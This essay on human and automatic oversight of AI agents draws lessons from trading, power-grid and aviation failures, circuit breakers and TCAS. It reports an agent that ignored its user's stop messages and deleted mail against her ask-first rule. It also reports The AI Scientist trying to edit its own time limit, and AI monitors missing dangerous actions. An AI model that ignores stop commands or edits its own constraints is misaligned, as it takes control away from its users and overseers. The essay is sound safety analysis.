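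Unlike most overseers, Yue was an expert, was watching, and understood enough within about a minute to tell the agent to stop. The delay came afterwards, because her commands had no effect. Like the corrections in the AI Village, they were chat messages, which an agent can ignore. Ending the process works whatever the model does, but Yue could do that only at the computer itself, so the amount of damage depended on how far away she was. If she had been at work or on a train, the agent could have finished before she reached it.

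The instruction to ask first had the same weakness, because it existed only as text in the agent's memory. If the e-mail account had blocked any deletion that Yue had not confirmed, losing the instruction would not have mattered. The agent later admitted breaking her rule and promised not to do it again, but another compaction could remove that promise too.

The evidence for this case is much weaker than for the other three. It consists of Yue's own posts and screenshots, with no independent investigation. The stakes were also fairly low. The commands in the screenshot refer to moving mail to the trash, and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she may have been able to recover them.

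### Unrecorded rescues

Three of these four interventions came too late, but this is weak evidence of how often human intervention fails. Investigators write long reports about disasters, but a person who corrects a fault in time may never mention it. The Lion Air crew who landed a faulty Boeing 737 MAX in October 2018 are well known mainly because the aircraft crashed on its next flight.

Suppose a company's overseers receive 1,000 calls for help a year and handle 990 of them successfully. If investigators examine only the ten failures, their reports will give the impression that escalation never works, although it succeeds 99% of the time.

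Looking only at failures can also give a false idea of their causes. Suppose that in all ten failures, the overseers had never rehearsed a response. That seems to show that rehearsal matters, but it depends on the successful calls:

| Successful calls without rehearsal | Failure rate without rehearsal | Failure rate with rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| 891 of 990 | 10 of 901, or 1.1% | 0 of 99 |
| 99 of 990 | 10 of 109, or 9.2% | 0 of 891 |

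In the first row, rehearsal may make no difference, because even a failure rate of 1.1% would produce about one failure in 99 calls on average. In the second, rehearsal seems to matter a great deal, although the ten accident reports would be identical in both cases.

Aviation tries to correct for this by studying ordinary flights as well as accidents. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a joint group of the US aviation regulator and the industry, analysed safety and operational data on how crews use modern cockpit systems. According to NBAA (2014), a business-aviation association, the data came from normal operations worldwide as well as from accidents and incidents. Records of normal flights can include cases where a crew corrects a malfunction and lands on time, which an accident database would miss.

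There seem to be no comparable data for AI agents. Anthropic has counted how often users interrupt its coding agent, but some of those interruptions may have prevented serious damage while others only changed a detail. A company could learn more by recording what each interruption prevented.

Even if many rescues go unrecorded, what investigators found about each failure still holds. Knight had no rule for disconnecting its router, and Yue's messages did not stop the agent.

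### The five points compared

| | Knight Capital | 2003 blackout | Qantas 32 | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time available** | 89 minutes before the losses began, then 45 while they grew | About an hour after the first major line failed | At least an hour and three-quarters | A few minutes |
| **Readable warning** | No: unread e-mails and a monitor without limits | No: silent alarms and phone calls that contradicted the screens | Yes: messages in order of urgency, with instructions | Yes: the agent's commands appeared in the chat |
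| **Means to stop** | Yes, but no rule on when to use it | Limited: few remote switches | Partial: one engine kept running after landing | Only at the computer itself |
| **Safe state** | Router disconnected from the market | Grid with some customers deliberately cut off | Holding pattern, while fuel lasted | Agent switched off |
| **Rehearsed procedure** | No | Written, but not rehearsed | Yes | No sign of one |

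Lack of time does not explain the failures at Knight and FirstEnergy. The Qantas crew spent about 50 minutes working through their messages. FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour before the cascade, and Knight's staff had longer than that before the firm lost any money.

A safe state also existed in all four cases, but only the Qantas crew reached theirs before they tried to understand the problem. Flying level had few downsides and kept their options open. Knight's staff searched for the fault first. Losses grew during the search, which led to a repair that made things worse. FirstEnergy's safe state was the hardest to choose, because operators who believed the grid was healthy would have had to black out part of a city. Yue tried to stop the agent early enough, but had no control that worked from where she was.

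If the manager on duty in the motor order case followed the Qantas example and paused the firm's agent before investigating, the pause would come seven minutes earlier. The manager would still need to investigate to deal with the copper, but the order would have stopped growing.

Two cases from earlier sections fit this pattern only in part. Citigroup's trader could cancel the order and did so within minutes of discovering the error, which limited the loss. The crew of Air France 447 could have kept their aircraft in a safe state for some time by barely touching the controls, but they did not recognise this and so could not benefit from it.

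Four cases cannot show which of the five points matters most. Even if each point were a yes or no, there would be 32 combinations, and these cases cover at most four. The Qantas crew had nearly every advantage, so their success does not show which ones they needed. The cases also differ in ways the table leaves out, such as the skill of the people involved and the consequences of stopping.

Applying the pattern to AI agents requires further caution because only the OpenClaw incident involved one, and none of the cases involved AI agents from different companies. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s finding that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail. Pilots also know from training that a damaged aircraft can often keep flying while they think, but a purchasing manager may not know what happens to half-finished orders when an agent stops.

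## Can the agents be paused until a person is ready?

A circuit breaker automatically pauses agents when a measured number, such as a price or a count of messages, reaches a set limit. It can act before anyone has decided to pause them, and it can work even in a crisis that nobody foresaw, as long as the crisis moves that number to the limit. US stock markets adopted circuit breakers after the crash of 1987, and most of the evidence about pausing interacting machines comes from markets.

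### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading US shares fell about 1,000 points within minutes, and most prices recovered almost as quickly. The final report by two US regulators, the SEC and the futures regulator CFTC, identifies a mutual fund's selling program as the main trigger, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 2:32 p.m., the fund began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The fund had once taken five hours to complete a trade at least as large, partly by hand, but this one took about 20 minutes.

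The volume target helped create a loop. Automated trading firms bought some of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would aim to sell 900 in the next. If reselling doubled the volume, it would aim to sell 1,800, even though nobody new wanted to own the contracts.

Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the automated firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts. At the fund's average price, they traded roughly $1.5 billion worth of contracts, and their holdings grew by roughly $11 million. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds. Orders to buy had shrunk from $6 billion that morning to $58 million.

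At 2:45:28, the futures exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling then eased, buyers returned and the price began to rise. The fund's program kept running until 2:51. According to CME Group, which owns the exchange, the program sold more than half its contracts while the market was rising. The same program therefore did far less harm once the other traders behaved differently, as one would expect in an interaction crisis.

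CME Group also says that the fund accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes before the lowest price. The company has an interest in defending its market and its customer, but the figure could be right, because a loop can continue with little help from whoever started it. In *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the "Flash Crash"*, Lee, Cheng and Koh found no direct link between the crash and high-frequency trading as such. They put more weight on strategies that respond to the same signals in similar ways, much like the crowding in Johnson and colleagues' model.

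### What five seconds could do

Five seconds is long enough for a person to react but not to investigate. Drivers in takeover experiments took 2.7 seconds on average to make a first response. A trader who was already watching and thought the price too low could have entered an order to buy, but nobody could have discovered the fund's program in that time. For software, the pause was long, lasting 200 times as long as the 25-millisecond crash that Johnson and colleagues illustrate.

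Lee and colleagues explain that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no order could lead to a trade. Buy orders could therefore accumulate instead of being filled on arrival, and the rapid reselling had to stop. The regulators concluded that a pause can give people time to reassess and programs time to reset.

The timing supports that conclusion, but one event cannot show that the price would have kept falling without the pause. Members of the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well that day but could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

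Individual shares kept falling after the futures began to recover. Procter & Gamble reached its lowest price at 2:47:15, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded for one cent at 2:47:54, almost two and a half minutes after the pause began. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices over 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

Pauses at individual firms made this second crisis worse. Trading systems at some firms shut down automatically, and staff then tried to work out whether the prices were real, how much the firm could lose and whether the exchanges would cancel trades. Each shutdown gave people time to think, but it could also remove orders that had been supporting prices. Generators in Spain had a similar effect in 2025 when they disconnected to avoid damage.

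A market-wide pause avoids this problem, but none of the market-wide circuit breakers triggered on 6 May. Lee and colleagues suspect that safeguards taking effect at different times in different markets worsened the crash. For example, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while other venues continued trading.

### Halts long enough for people

Regulators and exchanges responded with longer pauses. From June 2010, they halted trading in a large company's shares after a sharp price move. In 2012, the SEC approved a replacement called limit up-limit down, as its *Investor Bulletin* explains. It blocks trades outside a moving price range and pauses trading only if the price stays at the edge of that range. The table also draws on *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) and *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* (Vereckey).

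| Rule | What triggers it | Length of pause |
|---|---|---|
| E-mini futures, 2010 | Waiting orders would push the price outside a set range | 5 seconds |
| Single shares, 2010 | The price moves 10% within five minutes | 5 minutes |
| Limit up-limit down, for larger shares | The best quoted price stays at a limit for over 15 seconds. The limit is usually 5% from the recent average, and 10% near the opening and close | At least 5 minutes |
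| Whole US market | The S&P 500 falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close | 15 minutes |
| Whole US market | The S&P 500 falls 20% below the previous day's close | Rest of the day |

Five minutes might be enough for someone who has been following a share to check the news, and 15 for a meeting. A pause can also apply to only some orders. South Korea's exchange can suspend program trading, in which computers buy or sell baskets of shares, while other orders continue. It did so for five minutes on 7 April 2025, as new US tariffs drove share prices down around the world. The country's main index still closed more than 5% lower. The pause could give people time to think but could not remove their reasons for selling, so the fall does not mean it failed.

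### More than a thousand halts in a day

On 24 August 2015, prices fell sharply when the US market opened at 9:30 after heavy selling in Asia. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* (2016) reports 1,278 trading halts, 1,058 of them in exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that trade like shares. One investor said he tried to buy at the low prices but could not type his orders before prices recovered.

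Trading paused repeatedly in many funds. The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) covers 462 funds, and trading paused in 90 of them. Of those 90, 16 paused only once and 50 paused more than four times. One paused 11 times, for a total of at least 55 minutes.

The price used to set the limits caused part of the trouble. If a security had no trade at the opening, the rule used the midpoint between the first offers to buy and sell, which could be far from a realistic price. According to the SEC, most of the halts were in such securities. The exchanges changed the method in July 2016.

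Reopening caused further problems. ICI's *Traders, Start Your Engines*, a commentary from the fund industry's trade association, says the limits stopped trading but exchanges restarted it under different procedures. Some returned waiting orders to brokers, while others held them. One kept the reopening price within a range of the last trade, so a fund that had halted at an absurdly low price might reopen close to it. Some halts came within a minute of trading starting or restarting. The Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2017) describes a later amendment under which a pause lasts until the security's main exchange has reopened trading.

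The halts also slowed the recovery. Nadig (2015) notes in *Key Findings On SEC's Aug. 24 Data Dump* that 60% of the halts came while prices were rising from their lows.

Meanwhile, the market-wide breaker did not trigger, probably because it relied on old data. The S&P 500 index used Friday's closing prices for companies whose shares had not yet opened on the New York Stock Exchange, and by 9:35 only 38% of the index's companies listed there had opened. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints an SEC staff summary, reports that the index fell at most 5.2%, while the largest fund tracking it fell 7.8%. If the breaker had used the fund's price, the decline would have passed its 7% threshold.

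However, a halt might not have helped. The fund reached its low by 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40, so a 15-minute halt would have closed the market during the recovery.

The pauses were also strongly correlated. Gerig and Murphy found that the funds that moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those that followed it least. AI agents that share a model or a supplier could likewise hit their separate limits at the same time, leaving their overseers with a queue of paused agents to restart.

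### Rushing to beat the halt

Traders who expect a halt may sell before it starts, which brings the halt closer. Researchers call this the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, explain it with a model in which investors cannot adjust their holdings during a halt. Holding shares they cannot sell is risky, so as a halt becomes more likely, some investors sell and others will buy only at a lower price, and the falling price makes the halt more likely still.

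The researchers then examined E-mini trading from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached the threshold, price swings grew, sharp falls became more likely and trading volume rose. The model predicts this pattern, but large falls also come with bad news and forced selling, which could produce some of it even without a circuit breaker.

China's experience was worse. In January 2016, it introduced a market-wide circuit breaker with a first threshold of 5%. The breaker triggered on two of its first four days, and the authorities soon abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed its adjustment to new information.

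Shorter pauses in Europe did not show the effect. In *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, Clapham (2018) studied 3,271 brief interruptions on two large exchanges. Trading slowed as prices neared the threshold, and falling prices even began to reverse, whether or not the exchange published its limits. The findings may differ because traders have less reason to rush when they will be locked in only briefly, though the studies also differ in their markets and methods.

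Chen recommends basing thresholds on how much a market normally moves, and looking for direct signs of disorder instead of relying on price alone. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* (Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, 2019) presents a model in which a halt triggered by the size of price swings had milder side effects than one triggered by the price itself.

AI agents could also produce a magnet effect. An agent that must finish buying by evening and can detect that it is close to a spending limit has a reason to place its remaining orders early. There seems to be no evidence yet on whether agents do this.

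### What a pause needs among AI agents

A five-second pause would not help with the motor order. The two purchasing agents exchange messages only every two minutes, and after the pause they would have the same records and the same reasons to continue. In the futures market, by contrast, new buyers could arrive during the pause and change the situation. Nobody will correct the motor order until a person compares the two companies' totals, so the pause has to last until then.

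Suppose the firm's software allows only one change to an order per hour without approval. At 18:02, it blocks the second change and pauses the agent. The supplier's records still show an order for 900 motors, although the firm has asked for only 500. If the manager at dinner still takes 42 minutes to respond, it will be too late to cancel the copper for about 400 unwanted motors, compared with 12,000 without the pause.

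The pause stops the loss from growing, but it does not give the manager time to cancel the first copper order, because the merchant's cancellation period still ends at 18:20. If the merchant suspended that period during the pause, the manager would have 18 minutes left after lifting the pause, enough to cancel the order. The merchant would probably charge for this, because it could not sell the wire to anyone else in the meantime.

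The number of order changes is a good trigger because the firm can count them in its own log. Many other kinds of agent work have no such obvious number, and no measure as widely shared as a market price. The firm also needs to know how long the paused state remains safe. If it has enough motors to last until Tuesday, a pause that starts on Friday evening does little harm at first but would stop the factory by Wednesday.

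Half-finished transactions are harder to handle. The firm's agent may have accepted the supplier's fan order but not yet ordered the motors for it. The companies need to agree whether to complete, cancel or hold such a transaction. Otherwise, one may cancel an order that the other is still filling, much as exchanges treated waiting orders differently in 2015.

Restarting also needs a rule, or agents may immediately act on everything that accumulated during the pause, as the supplier's copper agent would have done. As a simple check, each company could first state the total it believes is on order. Here, one would state 500 and the other 900, exposing the mistake.

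### Who can stop whose agents

Financial regulators have already had to decide who can stop automated trading. Under European Union rules, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately. Exchanges must also be able to suspend a member's access and, in certain circumstances, cancel its unexecuted orders. These measures do not by themselves reverse completed trades.

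Rules for AI agents are less specific. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. An agent that buys motors would probably not count as high-risk. For governing single agents, Reid and colleagues recommend guidance published in 2026 by Singapore's government, by Australia's cybersecurity agency with its Five Eyes partners, and by the software-security group OWASP. Because that guidance is recommended for single agents, it probably doesn't settle how a company can stop someone else's agent.

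Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute divide deployments into three tiers according to the rules that the agents' owners have in common. The table applies these tiers to the motor order.

| Tier | Who could pause the agents | In the motor order |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation runs every agent | That organisation | If both companies belonged to one group, a single command could stop both purchasing agents and the copper agent |
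| Federated governance: several organisations accept shared rules | Each organisation for its own agents, and a shared operator if the rules allow it | A marketplace could suspend orders between the two companies and hold their cancellation periods |
| Open environment: no central authority | Each organisation for its own agents | The firm could pause its own agent and refuse messages, but could not stop the copper purchases |

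The first tier offers the most control in principle, but a company still has to build the command. Some of the platforms that Staufer and colleagues reviewed had no documented way to stop just one agent.

The second tier requires members to give an operator authority before a crisis. Stock exchanges show that competitors will accept this, since limit up-limit down applies to all of them. But exchanges have a regulator's backing, and a private marketplace might hesitate to suspend its largest customer.

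On the open internet, an organisation can protect itself by refusing to continue. This would stop the motor order from growing, because the loop needs both agents. In a larger network, the other agents could continue without the one that left. Reid and colleagues expect control at this tier to depend on voluntary standards and public infrastructure, such as ways to verify an agent's identity. Verification matters here because a request to stop is of little use if the recipient cannot tell who sent it.

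Interviews by Reid and colleagues suggest that few companies deliberately connect agents across business functions yet, so many could still build a stop command before they need one.

### The case against pausing

Pauses stop useful work along with harmful work. In March 2020, the US market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in ten days, after doing so only once in the previous three decades, and investors with good reasons to trade had to wait. According to Vereckey, Chen saw no obvious signs that the market was malfunctioning as it approached the threshold for a halt, and thinks it would probably have been fine without the halts.

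Still, a pause rule can be worthwhile even if most of the pauses it triggers are unnecessary. Suppose an unnecessary pause costs a company $200 in delayed work, while a pause during a real crisis saves $50,000. The rule then pays for itself if more than about one pause in 250 is justified. It saves less if frequent false alarms lead overseers to restart agents without looking, because a real crisis would then continue after a short break. Anyone who knows the limit could also trigger it on purpose. For example, a competitor could send a string of small changes to freeze the firm's purchasing on a busy day.

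A more basic objection comes from Lee and colleagues, who found in earlier market simulations that changing the rules during trading tended to cause more problems than it solved, because participants had to adjust to the new rules and again when the old ones returned. A milder rule might avoid some of these problems. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found that refusing trades beyond a price limit prevented price falls among simulated traders about as well as halting trading, if both rules used the same price range and time period. For purchasing agents, the equivalent would be to let ordinary orders through and refuse only unusual ones.

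Pausing is most dangerous when the process continues without the agent. Waymo's cars stopped as a precaution during the San Francisco blackout, and one then blocked an ambulance. An agent that cools a chemical tank cannot simply stop, because the tank will keep heating up. Designers could have the agent hold the last safe setting or hand over to a simpler controller, but some part of the system has to keep controlling the temperature while a person works out what to do.

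## Who should act first when there are only seconds?

If an agent runs a process that cannot safely stop, such as cooling a chemical tank, something has to act while a person works out what is wrong. A company can wait for the person or let a machine act first, and if there are only seconds, it has to choose in advance. People who build, study and secure agents disagree about which to do. Some want a person to approve every consequential action. Others want machines to supervise machines, while people set the limits and review the results. A compromise is to divide the work between people and machines according to how much time there is and whether the action can be undone.

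### The case for human approval

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users that "you're always in control", because the agent asks permission before consequential actions and users can easily interrupt it. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, quotes this as a typical promise of human oversight. ISACA's *RSA 2026 The Agent Revolution Is Already Here* describes a stricter model, in which an agent must stop and get a cryptographic signature from a person before any high-risk operation, such as transferring money or deploying code. The signature leaves a record that auditors can check.

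One argument for human approval is that agents make judgements as well as carry out tasks. Passi and Singh observed a biology laboratory where researchers were testing agents on routine analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's speed and then average across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and passed the benchmark. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. Because they had no deadline, the case supports human review but doesn't show that it would help in an emergency.

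People can sometimes judge quickly with the right display. The laboratory's lead researcher checked another analysis by plotting the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. The legs alternate when a fly walks, so he could see at a glance if the analysis had gone badly wrong. But the plot could still look normal if an error shifted every label by one video frame.

Another argument is accountability, since a person who approves an action can answer for it. Passi and Singh warn that this can become unfair when people take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. They call these people "moral crumple zones", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. They think that people need to know what an agent can and cannot do, see what it is doing and have real control over it to intervene effectively. Developers tend to provide pause buttons and approval prompts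 instead, because these are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

Passi and Singh think that human oversight will always be necessary, but that putting a person in the loop is not enough to provide it. They cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a simple question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages contained 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

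### The case for machine supervision

Emre Kazim, co-founder of the AI-governance company Holistic AI, argues in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall* (2026) that people cannot meaningfully supervise agents one decision at a time. In his view, human reviewers can at best explain a machine-speed failure after the damage is done. He wants separate AI systems to monitor the agents continuously, while people set the rules, design the escalation paths and remain responsible for the outcome. His company would benefit if others adopted this approach, but people selling different products make similar arguments.

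Security specialists have a particular reason to worry about speed, because attackers can also use agents. Witts (2026), in *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*, quotes Francis deSousa, Google Cloud's chief operating officer, as saying that a human in the loop is "just too slow" for many defences against such attacks. Witts reports that a breach can now take as little as 30 seconds. *The Authority Gap*, a security-industry article from ASIS International, calls the idea of a human reviewer as the ultimate safeguard for fast agents a "dangerous fallacy".

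Decisions within a company can be slower still. Agents act in seconds, while meetings, approvals and legal reviews take hours to months (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In an ISACA poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident, 32% thought they could do it within an hour, and 7% said it would take longer.

These arguments show that people are often too slow, but not that a machine would choose the right action. Automatic responses also leave people with less practice, which could worsen the loss of skill that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

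### Dividing the work by time and reversibility

The two camps' positions are closer than their slogans. Kazim wants companies to define when AI may act alone, when it must escalate and when it must halt, and he wants its actions to be reversible. The signature ISACA describes applies only to high-risk operations. Passi and Singh accept that agents lose much of their value if users must review every action, so they recommend deliberate stopping points where people can still change the outcome.

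The table shows one way to combine these ideas.

| | Someone can undo the action | Nobody can undo the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Minutes or hours available** | The agent acts and a person reviews the result | A person decides first |
| **Only seconds available** | A machine acts and a person reviews the result | A machine acts only under narrow rules that people tested and approved beforehand |

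The hardest decisions are in the bottom right, where either a wrong action or a delay can do permanent harm. The law does not settle who should make these decisions, but aviation has dealt with them for decades.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use in hiring. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

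- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The article does not generally require a person to approve each action. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

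Article 14 also sets no response time. A company could probably let a machine act first and still comply, as long as people could understand, monitor and override it. But a stop button that nobody could use in time would be hard to reconcile with the requirement for effective oversight.

The EU AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, says they now start on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III of the Act. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the changes.

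### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on both planes. A controller had told the Tupolev's crew to descend, while an automatic system had told them to climb.

The system, called TCAS, exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft and calculates the time until each one's closest approach. At high altitude, it warns pilots about traffic when 48 seconds remain and instructs them to climb or descend when 35 remain. The units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

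The times below come from the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a review by the US aviation regulator.

| Time (UTC) | Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 50 | TCAS warns both crews about traffic |
| 21:34:49 | 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 21:34:56 | 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. Both aircraft descend |
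| 21:35:03 | 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 21:35:13 | 19 | The controller tells the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft is on their right. It is on their left |
| 21:35:19 | 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller is busy at another screen |
| 21:35:24 | 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

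The controller was working alone and moving between two screens about three metres apart. Maintenance had disabled his visual collision warning and his main phone line, and the backup line did not work. A controller in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw a warning and tried to call him three times. The Karlsruhe controller could have broadcast a general warning on the emergency frequency, but the rules required him to coordinate with the responsible controller first. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, found that the Swiss air traffic company had for years tolerated leaving one controller on duty at night.

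Both crews followed their own companies' procedures. The Tupolev's flight manual treated controllers' instructions as most important and TCAS as an additional aid. The Boeing's operator had trained its crews to follow TCAS. On the Tupolev, a pilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The TCAS manufacturer's guide was unclear because it described the system as a backup to air traffic control but also instructed pilots to follow it when the two conflicted.

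As in the motor order, the danger came from a mismatch. The crews could probably have avoided the collision if both had followed the controller or both had followed TCAS. The controller had not told the Boeing to leave 36,000 feet, and if the Boeing had stayed there, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed while the other descended.

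A near miss in Japan had already exposed the danger in January 2001. A controller confused two flight numbers and told the crew of a climbing Boeing 747 to descend. They kept following his instruction after TCAS told them to climb, while the other aircraft's crew followed a TCAS instruction to descend. The pilots saw each other in time to avoid a collision, but an abrupt manoeuvre seriously injured nine people on the 747. Japan's investigators did not send their recommendations to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, until a few weeks after the Überlingen collision.

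In October 2002, the BFU recommended that ICAO give TCAS instructions priority over controllers' instructions. The BFU reasoned that TCAS gives an instruction only when other protections have failed, and that checking with a controller could use up the remaining time. International rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with a controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

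The rule divides the work by time. Controllers keep aircraft apart while minutes remain. When TCAS first warns about traffic, pilots should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre based on the display alone, because it is not precise enough. TCAS instructions take priority over the controller's only in roughly the last 35 seconds. Even then, the crew keeps control of the aircraft and has to carry out the instruction, normally within five seconds.

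### Waiting until the last moment

US fighter jets use the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control itself to prevent pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Pilots may be distracted, disoriented, or unconscious from a tight turn.

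Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a system that combines an aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system rolls the wings level and pulls the nose up at the last moment. The pilot doesn't have to do anything, but can override the manoeuvre.

Waiting gives the pilot as long as possible to act and makes a false alarm less likely. Fighter pilots often fly low or dive on purpose, so a system that acted earlier would interrupt many manoeuvres that were under control. Pilots might then stop trusting it or switch it off. But by the time the system acts, nobody can check its decision, and there may be no time to correct a mistake.

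The manufacturer credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in late 2014. The US Air Force Research Laboratory counts 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the most recent confirmed rescue in July 2020. These counts cover only rescues, so they do not show how often the system acts unnecessarily. In one case, the system began to recover an aircraft while the student pilot was unconscious and could not have responded to an alert. The US Navy plans to install Auto GCAS on its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

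Automation that acts first is not always safer. Auto GCAS acts only when a crash is imminent and normally leaves the aircraft in a safer position, from which the pilot can continue. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX also moved the aircraft without the pilots' approval, but a false sensor reading could activate it when there was no danger.

### Why aviation is only partly a guide

TCAS and Auto GCAS solve narrow problems. Engineers can define a collision exactly, measure altitude and speed, and model how an aircraft moves. The systems also choose from only a few actions. Even so, Auto GCAS drew on nearly three decades of research, and its flight tests on the F-16 began in 2009, five years before it entered service.

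An AI monitor may have to decide whether an order for 1,300 motors is a mistake, a fraud or the start of a busy season. The evidence needed to tell which may be in another company's records. Engineers cannot test every situation that might require such a judgement.

Unlike a mountain, an agent can also respond to the limits that people set. Passi and Singh describe a test of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system for automating research. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments run faster. A monitor that watched only for experiments over the limit could have missed the attempted edit.

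TCAS also depends on cooperation, because the units on two companies' aircraft use the same protocol to coordinate which aircraft will climb. Purchasing agents from different companies have no equivalent protocol. If each company's monitor responded to the motor order on its own, one might cancel an order while the other bought more copper to fill it.

The aviation evidence therefore supports fixed automatic rules more than it supports AI supervisors. The closest business equivalent to Auto GCAS is a hard limit on a quantity that software can measure reliably, like the blocks that stopped much of Citigroup's erroneous order. Like the aviation systems, such limits protect only against dangers that someone anticipated.

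### AI monitors as first responders

An AI monitor can look for dangers that fixed limits don't cover, and it can catch dangers that an inattentive person would miss. In Anthropic's test, an AI classifier blocked far more of the dangerous commands than the paid testers did. But in another test, Anthropic's two-stage classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions, so a company could not rely on it alone to prevent a disaster.

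Adding a second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose agents attempt 1,000 dangerous actions and the first monitor misses 17%, or 170 of them. A second monitor with the same miss rate but independent errors would reduce the misses to about 29 (1,000 × 0.17 × 0.17). If it caught only half of those 170, 85 would get through, and if it missed the same actions as the first, all 170 would.

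A monitor may make the same error as the agent it checks because both use the same AI model, learned from similar data or read the same misleading records. In the motor order, a monitor running on the same model as the supplier's agent might also read each new total as an additional order. Kazim's requirement that AI systems not monitor themselves is sensible, but a monitor from another company could still make this mistake. Giving the monitor the buyer's total might help more than changing its model, because the error would then be visible.

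Agents are also becoming harder for monitors to follow. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve difficult problems without showing their reasoning. It said other oversight methods could not yet fully replace visible reasoning. Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, said in December 2026 that tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were becoming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

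These limits matter less if the monitor can take only reversible actions. Suppose a monitor flags 400 harmless actions a day. If it held each one until a person could review it, the main harm would be delay, provided the process could safely wait. If it instead responded by permanently deleting files or cancelling contracts, it might create hundreds of problems a day.

### A last-moment rule for the motor order

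The supplier could apply Auto GCAS's principle to its copper purchases. The merchant accepts cancellations for 20 minutes, so the supplier's software could alert a manager at once and wait 19 minutes for an answer. If the manager didn't answer, the software would cancel any purchase that took the day's copper total above the usual amount.

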